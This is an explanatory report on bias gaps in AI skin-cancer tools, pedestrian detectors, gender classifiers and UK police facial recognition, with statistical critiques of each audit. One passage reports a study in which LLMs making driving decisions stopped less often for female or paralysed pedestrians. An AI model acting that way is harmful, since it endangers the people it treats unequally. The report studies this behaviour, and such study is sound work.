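Comparing two groups takes even more cases. Suppose a product is known to miss 5% of cancers on light skin and actually misses 10% on dark skin. A study would need roughly 200 cancers on dark skin to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference, which is close to a year of such cases from the UK's urgent referrals.

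### DermaSensor

DermaSensor is a handheld device for doctors who are not dermatologists. The doctor touches its tip to a lesion that already looks suspicious. The device shines white light into the skin, measures the light that scatters back at 47 wavelengths, and displays either "Monitor" or "Investigate Further".

The FDA authorised DermaSensor on 12 January 2024 through the De Novo route, which is for new kinds of device that have no predicate. Later devices of the same kind can now name DermaSensor as their predicate, so the evidence behind it may set the standard for them. Innolitics' *DEN230008 · Dermasensor, Inc. · QZS · Jan 12, 2024 · General, Plastic Surgery* (2024) reproduces the FDA's decision summary.

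The main trial involved 1,005 patients with 1,579 lesions in the United States and Australia, and doctors biopsied every lesion. The device flagged 214 of the 224 high-risk lesions, a sensitivity of 95.5%, and missed the other 4.5%. It also flagged 79% of the harmless lesions, which the FDA accepted because missing a cancer is much worse than an unnecessary referral.

DermaSensor's *Clinical Compendium 2025* (2025) gives the sensitivity as 96.5% for skin types I–III and 92.2% for types IV–VI, and the company describes these as similar. Given the total of 224 lesions, the percentages imply 6 misses among 173 lesions in the lighter group and 4 among 51 in the darker one. The miss rates are therefore 3.5% and 7.8%, more than twice as high on darker skin. (A company release, DermaSensor (2023), counted 48 cancers in the darker group. The larger number may include some severely atypical moles,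 which the trial grouped with melanoma.)

Ten misses are too few to show whether this difference is real. If the miss rate were the same for all skin tones, chance alone would put four or more of the ten misses in the darker group about 17% of the time. The data are consistent with both the company's claim of similar performance and a doubled miss rate on darker skin.

The device also raised fewer false alarms on darker skin, correctly clearing 25.1% of the harmless lesions on types IV–VI and 18.7% on types I–III. Pulse oximeters show the same pattern of more misses and fewer false alarms on darker skin. The AUC was nearly the same in both groups (0.764 and 0.779), so the device may rank lesions about equally well on all skin while its fixed threshold flags slightly fewer lesions on darker skin.

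These figures may also be weak evidence about people with very dark skin. Only 18 of the 276 patients with skin types IV–VI were type VI. Of the trial's 1,005 patients, 976 were White and seven were Black, so at least 247 of the 276, or nearly 90% of the "darker" group, must have been White people who tan easily.

The trial had 12 cases of melanoma, the most dangerous of the three cancers the device looks for, in skin types IV–VI, again including severely atypical moles. The device caught ten, and the primary care doctors caught eight without it. The FDA called this "suggestive of a margin of safety". The confidence interval for the device's miss rate runs from 2% to 48%, and for the doctors' from 10% to 65%, so the results are also compatible with the device doing worse than the doctors.

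The company says melanin does not affect its method. This claim needs better evidence, because the device uses light from 360 to 810 nanometres, a range in which melanin absorbs strongly and unevenly. Software could learn to correct for this from enough examples of dark skin, but of the 700 training cases with a recorded skin type, eight were type V and three were type VI. A separate set that the company used to tune the software had 70 cases of types V and VI.

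A doctor makes the final decision, so the device's benefit to patients depends on how well doctors do with its help. In one of the company's studies for the FDA, 77 primary care doctors decided from photographs whether to refer a patient, then saw the device's result and decided again. With the device, the share of melanomas they referred rose from 68.8% to 75.4%, but the results by skin type were less encouraging.

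| Skin type | Melanomas | Referred without the device | Referred with the device |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 4 | 74.0% | 81.2% |
| II | 9 | 80.7% | 86.1% |
| III | 7 | 59.6% | 75.1% |
| IV | 2 | 72.7% | 57.8% |
| V | 3 | 45.5% | 48.1% |

Weighted by the number of melanomas, referrals rose from 72% to 81% for types I–III and fell from 56% to 52% for types IV and V. The gap between the groups widened from 16 to 29 points while the overall result improved. The darker group included only five melanomas, so one misleading device result could account for the whole fall. Still, the study provides no evidence that the device helps doctors equally on all skin.

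The FDA responded to the limited data in two ways. Under the device's labelling, doctors should base referral for suspicious pigmented lesions on skin types IV–VI primarily on clinical concern. According to The Hospitalist, the agency also requires the company to test the device after launch in groups representative of the US population, including groups that had few melanomas in the earlier studies.

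That follow-up study began in October 2024. Its target is 396 patients aged 40 or over, of any ethnic group, with a lesion that may be melanoma (ClinicalTrials.Veeva, *DermaSensor Postmarket Surveillance Study*). It is expected to finish in September 2027 (MediFind, *DermaSensor Postmarket Surveillance Study*). In the main trial, 3.6% of the lesions that the FDA used to judge melanoma detection in skin types IV–VI were melanomas or severely atypical moles. At that rate, with one lesion per patient, the new study would include about 14 such lesions if all its patients had types IV–VI, and about four if the share of patients with those types were the same as in the main trial. The study could detect a severe failure on dark skin, but it is too small to show that the gap is closed.

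### DERM in the NHS

Skin Analytics, a British company, makes DERM (Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy), which hospitals use to assess patients urgently referred by a GP for suspected skin cancer. Staff photograph the lesion with a smartphone and a magnifying lens. A dermatologist reviews the case if DERM labels the lesion cancer or pre-cancer, but if DERM labels it benign, the patient leaves the urgent pathway, possibly without a dermatologist seeing the picture. A cancer missed by DERM is therefore more dangerous than one missed by a tool that only advises a doctor.

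NICE's August 2024 draft, *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions*, called for more research before the NHS used DERM, an AI tool for assessing skin lesions. Only about 3% of the data came from people with black or brown skin. In May 2025 NICE instead recommended DERM for three years while the company gathers more evidence, with a healthcare professional reviewing the cases of people with black or brown skin. The evidence for this group had not improved, as the committee received no new data on it during the consultation, according to NICE's *Equality impact assessment*.

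In company data from NHS services, covering 27,747 lesions with known outcomes, DERM caught 97% of cancers and 95% of melanomas across all patients. It missed no cancers on Fitzpatrick types 5 and 6, but NICE's guidance does not give the number of cancers in that group.

If 6% of the 27,747 lesions were cancers, as among urgent referrals in general, there were about 1,700 cancers. If 0.5% of those were on dark skin, there were roughly eight. Ethnic group and Fitzpatrick type don't match exactly, so the real number could be several times higher or lower. With eight cancers and no misses, the true miss rate could be as high as 37%. Software that missed one cancer in five would still catch all eight about 17% of the time.

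Published trials provide almost no evidence about people with black skin, who made up none of the participants in one trial and 1% in another. A separate NHS evaluation by NIHR ARC KSS, a publicly funded research group, found similar sensitivity across Fitzpatrick skin types, but it describes the subgroup results as exploratory. It also measured the whole pathway, including second readers who checked DERM's decisions. These readers overturned 754 of DERM's proposed discharges and found seven cancers among them, most of them low-risk.

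Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* states that there is no evidence that DERM underperforms on black or brown skin. That is true, but there were so few cancers that such evidence could hardly exist. The company's *Over 230,000 patients assessed across the UK* lists a multicentre evaluation across darker skin tones among its research. NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies*, revised in March 2026, still rates the evidence on this question as limited. The plan defines black or brown skin as Fitzpatrick types 5 and 6, although clinical experts had advised NICE that studies should measure skin colour with a spectrophotometer.

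For now, the NHS relies on people to cover the uncertainty. Skin Analytics' platform can automatically send patients with skin types 5 and 6 to a clinician when DERM would otherwise discharge them. This adds little work, since the company puts these patients at 2–4% of the total. It protects them if reviewers catch what the software misses, but dermatologists also did worse on dark skin when they judged the DDI photographs. The review is also advisory, so each hospital can decide whether to use it. Skin Analytics reports that 25 NHS organisations use DERM, and that NHS England's December 2025 guidance encourages them to let it work without a second reader once they are confident in their setup.

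## Do pedestrian detection audits tell us about the cars on the road?

The pedestrian audits test research models. These miss children far more often than adults, and the gap has persisted across generations of detectors. The evidence for a skin tone gap is much weaker than early reports suggested. How either result applies to a car on the road depends on everything the car does besides finding people in single images.

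### How testers score a detector

A pedestrian detector takes a camera image and returns boxes, each around something the model has classified as a person, with a confidence score between 0 and 1. Testers compare these boxes with boxes that people have drawn by hand. The measure of agreement is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover:

IoU = shared area / combined area

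A person usually counts as detected if the detector's box and the hand-drawn box have an IoU of at least 0.5. The miss rate is the share of hand-drawn boxes without such a match.

An audit's result also depends on how confident the model must be before a detection counts. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, ran eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians in street scenes from 31 European cities. One of them, ALFNet, missed 7% of the pedestrians when every detection counted and 61% when only detections with a confidence of at least 0.75 counted. Car makers must choose a threshold too, and a low one finds more people but makes the car brake for things that are not there.

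Under the overlap rule, the same error in box placement is more likely to count as a miss for a small person than for a large one. Suppose a child fills a box 20 pixels wide and 50 tall, and an adult fills one of 40 by 100. If the detector places both boxes 6 pixels too far right and 6 too low, the IoU is 0.67 for the adult, which counts as a detection, and 0.45 for the child, which counts as a miss. Some of the children counted as missed may therefore have a box nearby that is slightly out of place.

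Small boxes also contain less information, and a child's box stays small for longer as a car approaches. With a typical camera, an adult 1.7 metres tall might be 50 pixels high in the image at a distance of 34 metres, while a child 1.1 metres tall would reach that height at 22 metres. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers the 12-metre difference in almost 0.9 seconds. If the detector needs 50 pixels to be reliable, the driver or the software has that much less time to react to the child.

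Obstacles make this worse. When something hid a pedestrian's ankle, knee or hip, the miss rate in Khoshkdahan and colleagues' tests rose by 21 percentage points on average. Hiding a wrist, elbow or shoulder added 12 points, and hiding an eye, ear or the nose added 5. A parked car that hides an adult's legs can hide most of a child. The dataset has no age labels, so the experiment is only indirect evidence of this danger to children.

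The detectors were also worse at detecting people seen from the side, as pedestrians crossing in front of a car usually are. Their miss rate for these people was about 3 percentage points higher than for people facing the car and 6 points higher than for people facing away. All these differences had the same direction among people more than 110 pixels tall, so small size cannot be the whole explanation.

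### The first audits

*Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) was the first audit by skin tone. It used BDD100K, a set of photographs taken from cars in New York and the San Francisco Bay Area. Crowdworkers sorted the pedestrians in the training images into Fitzpatrick skin types I–III and IV–VI, and the researchers labelled the smaller validation set themselves. They left out anyone whose bounding box covered fewer than 10,000 pixels, because labellers could not agree on the skin tone of smaller figures.

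The team then tested eight publicly available models using average precision, a 0-to-100 score that rewards finding people and penalises false alarms. At the usual IoU threshold of 0.5, the models scored 92.0 on lighter skin and 91.4 on darker skin. At a stricter threshold of 0.75, the scores were 67.1 and 55.9. The models found people with darker skin about as often as people with lighter skin but placed the boxes around them less accurately.

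A badly placed box can give a car the wrong distance or direction, but the car still has a person to react to. The 11-point gap is also uncertain, because the validation set had only 100 people with darker skin. The researchers calculated that a score for that group could be off by 17 points, which is more than the gap. To confirm a gap of 5 points, they would have needed about 12,000 people with lighter skin and 4,000 with darker skin, more than they knew of in any academic driving dataset.

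The team also looked for a cause of the gap. Removing partly hidden people from the test did not close it. At night the model did better on people with darker skin, though only 15 of them appeared in the night images. The training set had 3.5 times as many people with lighter skin, so the team made errors on people with darker skin count for more during training. Tripling the weight of those errors raised the strict score from 53.5 to 58.3 on darker skin and from 59.8 to 63.4 on lighter skin, which narrowed the gap from 6.3 points to 5.1.

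*Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandão, 2019) labelled the people in another image set as children or adults and as male or female. The 24 top methods on a leading pedestrian benchmark all missed children more often than adults. This difference was statistically significant, but the difference between male and female pedestrians was not. Most of these methods predate the neural networks that detectors use today, so the audit did not show whether newer models had the same problem.

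### A skin tone gap that disappeared between versions

*Unveiling the Blind Spots* (Li, Sarro and colleagues, 2023) tested eight neural-network detectors, four of them general models that recognise many kinds of object and four built for pedestrians. The team used 8,311 images from four sets of street scenes and labelled pedestrians' age and gender by hand. Two people judged each pedestrian separately, and a third settled disagreements. They included only pedestrians who were at least 50 pixels tall and mostly in view.

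The detectors missed 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults on average, so a child was nearly twice as likely as an adult to go undetected. The paper's headline figure of 20.14% is the difference between these two rates in percentage points. The gap was significant for all eight detectors.

Better detectors missed far fewer adults and children, but they improved proportionally more on adults, a pattern the average hides. Faster R-CNN, one of the best detectors overall, missed 5% of adults and 26% of children, a fivefold difference. CSP, one of the worst, missed 38% of adults and 50% of children.

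Only 591 of the 20,115 people with an age label were children. That is enough to establish a gap of 20 points, since the margin of error on the children's miss rate is about 4 points either way, but too few for finer comparisons. Li and colleagues report that the gap grew from 22 points by day to 25 at night, but judging from the percentages, only 71 children appeared in the night images, which makes the margin about 11 points.

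The skin tone gap almost disappeared when the paper was revised. The first version, which had a title about dark-skinned people being at more risk on the street, reported a miss rate 7.52 percentage points higher for dark skin than for light skin. A later version reports a gap of 0.44 points in the opposite direction, with the detectors missing 30.2% of people with light skin and 29.7% of people with dark skin. Both versions report miss rates in dry weather, and these show where the change came from.

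| Detector | Light skin, earlier version | Dark skin, earlier version | Light skin, later version | Dark skin, later version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 6.5% | 33.7% | 4.2% | 3.5% |
| RetinaNet | 8.8% | 33.2% | 6.6% | 3.8% |
| Faster R-CNN | 4.7% | 3.0% | 4.6% | 2.6% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.0% | 2.8% | 3.9% | 2.6% |
| ALFNet | 34.7% | 37.0% | 34.9% | 36.9% |
| CSP | 52.9% | 57.1% | 53.1% | 57.0% |
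| MGAN | 44.5% | 47.9% | 44.7% | 47.8% |
| PRNet | 51.6% | 53.0% | 52.0% | 52.9% |
| Average | 26.1% | 33.4% | 25.5% | 25.9% |

Two detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, accounted for almost nine tenths of the original gap. In the later version, their miss rates are about 30 percentage points lower for dark-skinned people but only about 2 points lower for light-skinned people. Results for the other six detectors hardly changed. A better model or a different setting would normally help both groups, so most likely something went wrong with the images of dark-skinned people the first time, though the tables alone cannot show what.

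The later average of 0.44 points combines differences in opposite directions. The four general detectors missed pedestrians with light skin more often, by 1.4 to 3.9 points, while three of the four pedestrian detectors missed those with dark skin more often, by 1.4 to 3.4 points. These small differences do not indicate a general skin tone gap.

The two skin tone audits agree more than their titles suggest. Li and colleagues used existing skin tone labels for BDD100K, and their counts (2,724 people with lighter skin and 789 with darker skin) match those of the training images that Wilson and colleagues labelled. Li and colleagues counted a person as detected at an IoU of 0.5, and Wilson and colleagues had also found almost no gap at that threshold. The second audit was not an independent check, though, because both used photographs from the same dataset and the same set of labels.

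The paper came out in a journal in 2025 as *Bias Behind the Wheel*, but the earlier result is still cited. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake, 2024) cites the first version for the claim that detectors miss pedestrians with darker skin more often. Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite the 2019 result for 2.8% lower precision on darker skin in low light. In the original tables, however, 2.8 points is the gap across all lighting conditions, and precision is higher on darker skin in the night images.

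### What simulation adds

Pathiraja and colleagues tested DETR, a transformer-based detector, on images from the driving simulator Carla and on real photographs from FACET, the benchmark with Monk skin tone scale labels. They used Carla because it can show the same street with only the pedestrian changed, which photographs cannot do.

The team filled a simulated town with one type of pedestrian at a time and varied the fog. Gender and skin tone made little difference, but the detector always did worse on child-sized figures. The gap shrank as the fog thickened, because adults became harder to find too. It also vanished for figures close to the car, where the model's confidence scores were about the same for children and adults. This fits the explanation that children are hard to detect mainly because they look small, although the team measured closeness by the size of the bounding box, not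 by distance on the road.

The simulated skin tone result is weaker. The comparison used one character for each skin tone, with only the face and hands uncovered. The researchers suspected from the model's attention maps that it relied on the whole body, which would make a few patches of skin unimportant. That may also be true of people in winter coats, but the result is less informative about people in summer clothes.

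Across the whole set of real FACET photographs, the detector found people with lighter skin more often. When the researchers kept only images in which everyone had the same skin tone, the detector did better on darker skin by most measures, so whether a skin tone gap appeared depended on who else was in the picture.

### From a research model to a car

Li and colleagues argue that their results are relevant to real cars because carmakers build on the same open systems. For example, Apollo, the driving platform of the Chinese company Baidu, uses a detector from the YOLO family, which also includes YOLOX. But a company's own training images and threshold can change the result greatly. CSP, which was trained on pictures of European cities, missed 38% of adults across all four image sets in the audit but more than 60% of the people with skin tone labels, all of whom came from the American images.

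Pedestrian detection audits are better evidence for the causes of performance gaps in cars on the road than for the size of those gaps. Children look smaller than adults in camera images, and parked cars can hide them, whichever company trained the model. To avoid the gap, a company would have to address this specifically, for example by collecting many more images of children, and outsiders can't tell whether it has.

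A car also has many chances to detect the same person. Suppose its detector misses 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults in each image, as in the audit, and the software fails to register a person only if the detector misses them in five consecutive images. If the misses were independent, the car would miss 1.6% of children and 0.08% of adults. The gap would shrink from 20 percentage points to 1.5, but a child would be more than 20 times as likely as an adult to go undetected, compared with about twice as likely in a single image. But misses are not independent, because whatever hides a child in one image usually hides the child in the next. Tracking people across images therefore helps less than this calculation suggests, and it helps least with the children who are hardest to detect.

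Many driverless cars use radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, in addition to cameras. Lidar works in the dark and does not depend on the colour of a person's skin or clothes in the way a camera does. But a child reflects fewer pulses than an adult, and a parked car blocks both lidar and cameras. According to Pathiraja and colleagues, some automated vehicles use cameras alone, so a result for a car with lidar is little evidence of how a car without it performs.

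Software can still misinterpret what it detects when a car has extra sensors. In 2018 an Uber test car with lidar and radar killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software classified her as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle, and kept changing its prediction of where she would go. An audit that only checks for a box around each person would not catch this kind of failure.

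### Tests of whole cars

Safety organisations can test a car without access to its secret software by driving it at a dummy on a closed track, which tests the sensors, tracking and brakes together. In 2019 the American Automobile Association tested four new saloons with automatic braking for pedestrians. At 20 miles per hour in daylight, the cars hit an adult dummy crossing the road in 60% of runs and a child dummy that darted out from between two parked cars in 89%.

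This is the most direct evidence that products protected children less well, but it does not isolate the effect of size. The child was running and hidden while the adult was in plain view, so an adult who ran out from behind a van might have fared just as badly. The cars are also seven years old now, and newer systems brake better.

In 2025 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, found a different kind of gap. It tested three cars at night with an adult dummy in several outfits. A Honda CR-V and a Mazda CX-5 often hit the dummy when it wore reflective strips like those on a road worker's jacket, while a Subaru Forester stopped in nearly every run. Clothing meant to make people visible to drivers apparently made them harder for two of the systems to recognise. The Subaru's result shows that the failure was avoidable. The audits of research models could not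 have found it because none of them labelled clothing.

In 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) adopted FMVSS 127, a standard that requires automatic braking in new cars and vans. In its pedestrian tests, the car has to stop without touching a dummy. One daylight test uses a child dummy that runs out from behind parked vehicles, but the tests in the dark use only adult dummies.

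A car has to pass the child test separately, so good results with adults cannot make up for hitting the child. Under the old oximeter rules, by contrast, errors on dark skin could be masked by the overall A<sub>RMS</sub>. Still, a pass shows only that the car stopped for one kind of child, in daylight, under set conditions.

As adopted, the standard gave most makers until September 2029 to comply, and the industry's main trade group challenged it in court in January 2025. It applies only to new vehicles, and Americans commonly keep cars for more than a decade, so cars built before the standard would still make up much of the traffic well into the 2030s.

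Crash records cannot show whether automated cars hit children at a higher rate than adults. US rules require companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving, but the reports do not show how many children the cars encountered and avoided, which is needed to calculate the rate.

In January 2026 a driverless Waymo taxi struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, and NHTSA opened an investigation. Waymo said that the child ran out from behind a tall parked car, and that its system detected the child immediately and braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before impact. If that is right, the detector worked, and the question is whether the taxi should have been driving more slowly past parked cars outside a school. The crash doesn't show whether Waymo's software generally detects children later than adults.

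### A gap that detection audits cannot see

A car that detects everyone equally well could still treat them differently. Some researchers now use general language models, or models that also read images, to make driving decisions. In *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models stop equally often for different pedestrians. They cite American research in which drivers yielded less often to Black pedestrians, who waited 32% longer to cross.

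The team turned real street photographs into 3,157 written scenes in which a pedestrian was about to cross. They then added a detail about the person, such as gender, age, skin tone or disability, and left everything else unchanged. Qwen-3, an open model, stopped in 92% of the scenes when the text gave no gender, 61% when the pedestrian was female, and only 10% when the pedestrian was paralysed. The other three models nearly always stopped, though Llama-3.1 also stopped less often for paralysed pedestrians, at 95%.

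For models that take images as input, the team could not change the pedestrian while keeping the rest of the image the same, so they compared each model's decision with its own prediction about the pedestrian. These decisions also differed by predicted skin tone and ethnicity. This evidence is weaker, because whatever in an image led the model to predict a certain ethnicity, such as the street or the light, might also have affected its decision to stop.

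These models were small or, in the case of OpenAI's GPT-4o, old, and the researchers had not adapted any of them for driving. The results do not describe any car on sale, but they show that a carmaker that used such a model to decide when to yield would need to test for bias in that decision as well as in pedestrian detection.

### Why nobody can say whether the gap has closed

The age gap in pedestrian detection persists on benchmarks, as far as anyone has checked. Whether it persists in new products and in cars already on the road remains unanswered, mostly for practical reasons.

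The first is data. *LTV-YOLO* (2026), which describes a thermal-camera detector for young pedestrians, notes that traditional datasets have no age labels and often fail to represent young people in varied conditions. Li and colleagues had to create their own labels and found 591 children in four datasets. Suppose a modern car's software misses 2% of adults and 3% of children. A tester would need about 1,700 labelled children to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference, even if the adult rate were known exactly. Detecting the same relative difference takes more children as misses become rarer.

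Car makers could collect enough images of children, because their test fleets drive past schools every day. But no US rule requires them to label those images by age or publish miss rates by group, and they don't do so voluntarily. An outside tester with a track and a child dummy can check whether a car stops, but only in a few situations and only for the models the tester can afford to buy.

Nor has anyone repeated a pedestrian audit on the same systems. In facial analysis, auditors named commercial products and later tested them again, but the pedestrian audits named research models that no company had to defend. Khoshkdahan and colleagues retested several detectors from the 2023 audit in 2025, but they looked at pose and hidden limbs and had no labels for age. They also trained a general YOLO model further on pedestrian images. At the strictest threshold, this cut the extra misses for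 people standing with their legs together from 12.6 to 6.8 points, but the extra misses for people seen from the side, compared with people seen from behind, rose from 7.7 to 11.5. A carmaker that made the same change to its software could narrow one gap while widening another, and would not notice without labelled tests for both.

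## What happened after gaps in facial analysis and facial recognition were published?

Facial analysis is the only one of the four cases with before-and-after figures for the same commercial products, because auditors tested them in 2017 and again in 2018. The companies narrowed the gap within months. British police, who use the related technology of facial recognition, learned of a gap in 2024, narrowed it and then let it widen again.

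The auditors tested gender classification, in which software guesses from a photograph whether a person is male or female. The police use facial recognition. In verification, the software compares two photographs and decides whether they show the same person, as at a passport gate. In identification, it searches a database for the faces most like the one in a photograph. A false positive is a match between two different people. American police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family after such an error, according to *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*, a web page from the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against harmful uses of AI.

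### Gender Shades

Joy Buolamwini, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades* in 2018. They tested gender classifiers from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, whose service is called Face++. All three companies sold online access to their classifiers, which returned a label for each photograph a software developer submitted. Buolamwini and Gebru used this access, so they didn't need the companies' code or cooperation.

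In some widely used face datasets, only about 5% of the people had darker skin, so Buolamwini and Gebru built their own test set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from photographs of members of parliament in six countries. Women made up 45% of it and people with darker skin 46%. They classified each person's skin as lighter or darker by Fitzpatrick type, then scored the systems separately on lighter-skinned men, lighter-skinned women, darker-skinned men and darker-skinned women.

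All three products did worst on darker-skinned women. IBM's and Face++'s mislabelled about a third of them and Microsoft's about a fifth, while random guessing would have mislabelled half. The overall error rates, from 6% to 12%, largely obscured this gap.

On 19 December 2017, before the results were public, the auditors sent each of the three companies a copy of the paper without the companies' names. The *New York Times* reported the results on 9 February 2018, and Buolamwini and Gebru named the companies in their conference presentation on 24 February. Computer security researchers similarly warn the maker of a flawed product privately and allow time for a repair before they publish.

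IBM released a new version 66 days after the private warning, the day before the conference presentation. Microsoft and Megvii took 189 and 190 days.

### The repeat audit

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the *Gender Shades* test on 21 August 2018 with the same photographs, adding Amazon and the smaller firm Kairos. The gap in the table is the difference in error rate, in percentage points, between the groups on which a product did worst and best.

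| Company | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii (Face++) | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 |

The three named companies' error rates on darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Kairos mislabelled 22.50% of these women and Amazon 31.37%, while neither mislabelled any lighter-skinned men.

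IBM's result was the weakest of the three. Raji and Buolamwini measured an error rate of 17% on darker-skinned women, but IBM had reported 3.5% in its own replica of the audit. IBM had counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident, while the auditors counted every answer. An application that labels every face would have the higher error rate. The auditors were lenient in one respect, because they left out any photograph in which the software found no face.

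### Did naming the companies cause the repair?

The audit probably contributed to the improvement. IBM and Microsoft referred to *Gender Shades* when they released their new versions, and the improvement was largest for the group that the audit had singled out. In August 2018, the two companies that the audit had not named had error rates similar to those of the named companies a year earlier.

The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weak, though, because nobody had tested them in 2017. They may have been improving just as fast from a worse start. Raji and Buolamwini also chose them for specific reasons, Amazon because it was promoting its software to police and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first audit. Kairos therefore knew about the problem and still had a gap of 22.5 points six months after publication. The three named companies had the three smallest gaps of the five,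 but this would happen by chance one time in ten if naming made no difference.

The companies may also have improved on the test more than on faces in general. Nobody gave them the photographs between the two audits, but pictures of members of parliament are public and the paper explained how to assemble the set, so a company could build a replica, as IBM did. Raji and Buolamwini recognised the risk and recommended testing the products on a separate, equally balanced set of faces.

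Repeating the audit can no longer settle the question. The Algorithmic Justice League has stopped distributing the photographs, because European data protection law now covers many of them, and has released only the products' outputs from the original study. Two of the three products are also gone. IBM left the facial recognition market in 2020, during the protests after George Floyd's murder, and Microsoft announced that it would retire gender classification. Amazon announced no comparable repair during the audit period, but in 2020 it paused police use of its software for at least a year.

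To train fairer software, IBM assembled a collection of varied faces from photographs on Flickr, but the site's users had never agreed to this use of their pictures.

Naming the companies probably sped up the repair, since three large firms acted within about six months of the warning. The repair was also unusually easy because each company controlled its own software, could update it without replacing equipment, and became more accurate overall by fixing the gap. Publicity is only one of several incentives, and the police case below shows what can happen when those conditions are missing.

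### Matching faces is a separate problem

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests facial recognition algorithms that developers submit to it. Its 2019 study covered 189 of them, a majority of the industry. In verification, false positive rates were 10 to 100 times higher for Asian and African American faces than for white faces, depending on the algorithm. African American women often had the highest rates. Progress on gender classification is therefore weak evidence that the same industry has closed its gaps in matching faces.

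The exceptions included many algorithms from Chinese developers, which had low false positive rates on East Asian faces. This suggests that training images are part of the cause. A few of the most accurate algorithms for searching databases also had no detectable gap in false positives.

A more recent figure suggests that large differences remain. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, reports, citing the Federation of American Scientists, that the leading system in March 2025 wrongly matched West African women over 65 at 358 times the rate for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50.

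These figures do not show that the gap has grown since 2019, because the 2019 range compared broad racial groups, while the newer ratio compares two narrow groups that differ in region, sex and age. A ratio also does not show how common the errors are. Suppose the software wrongly matches one pair of Eastern European men in a million. At 358 times that rate, it would wrongly match one pair of West African women in about 2,800. Searching photographs of 10,000 such men would return a wrong match about once in a hundred searches, while searching photographs of 10,000 such women would return three or four wrong matches per search on average. If the men's rate were one in a billion, the same ratio would matter far less.

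### The police database

British police use facial recognition to search the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody photographs. An officer submits an image of an unknown person, perhaps from a security camera or a phone, and the software returns a list of similar faces. Police call this retrospective facial recognition. In March 2026, 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales were also using live recognition, which scans people as they pass a camera, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office.

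Trained staff and then an investigating officer are supposed to check every suggestion. The system runs about 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on it.

The software comes from the German company Cognitec. For *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, used images of 401 volunteers that the Metropolitan Police had collected in 2022. The laboratory searched for the volunteers among about 180,000 custody photographs, split equally between men and women and between Asian, Black and White people.

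In 3,513 of the laboratory's searches, the volunteer's own photograph was in the database, and a good system should find it. In the other 3,914 it was not, so anyone the software returned was a false positive. The software scores the similarity of each pair of faces and returns only matches that score above a threshold. A strict threshold reduces false positives but also excludes some genuine matches.

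| Threshold | Right person found | False positives, White | False positives, Asian | False positives, Black | False positives, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

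The system is very accurate by the usual measure, with the correct photograph ranked first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches when no threshold was set. The gap appears when the person is missing from the database. In those searches, at a threshold of 0.80, the software returned a wrong person 5.5% of the time for Black volunteers and 0.04% of the time for White volunteers.

That is a ratio of more than 100 to 1, but it is imprecise because the standard error of the White rate is as large as the rate itself, which suggests that the rate comes from a single false match. As the threshold drops to 0.70, the ratio shrinks to about 4 to 1 while the difference grows from 5 percentage points to 39. The gap between Black and White people is well established, but its measured size depends on the threshold.

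At a threshold of 0.90 there were no false positives, but a gap opened in the genuine matches, with the software finding 98% of Asian, 91% of White and 87% of Black volunteers.

A false positive puts people whose photographs are in the database at risk, since one of them may become a suspect. The person wrongly matched usually belongs to the same group as the person in the submitted image. The laboratory estimated which groups would be wrongly returned as the top candidate if police searched for people in proportion to arrests, using a threshold of 0.70. Black women would be 9% of those wrongly suggested, although they make up about 1% of the arrests in the laboratory's figures. White men, who make up 69% of arrests, would be 29%.

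The rates in police use may be higher than in the laboratory, because the police database is about a hundred times as large as the test database and contains more lookalikes. The volunteers' photographs were also sharp and mostly well posed, unlike many security camera stills.

### A stricter threshold, for a month

UK police knew about the gap in their facial recognition software for more than a year before the public did. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation by Wilding and Boffey for Liberty Investigates and the *Guardian*, describes internal documents of the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces. Home Office tests in 2022 found more false positives among women than men, and differences between racial groups. In September 2024 police chiefs learned from a National Physical Laboratory review that the software was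 more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under.

The council responded by ordering a higher threshold, which it said significantly reduced the effect of the bias by race, age and sex. The higher threshold also cut the share of searches that produced a potential match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change the following month.

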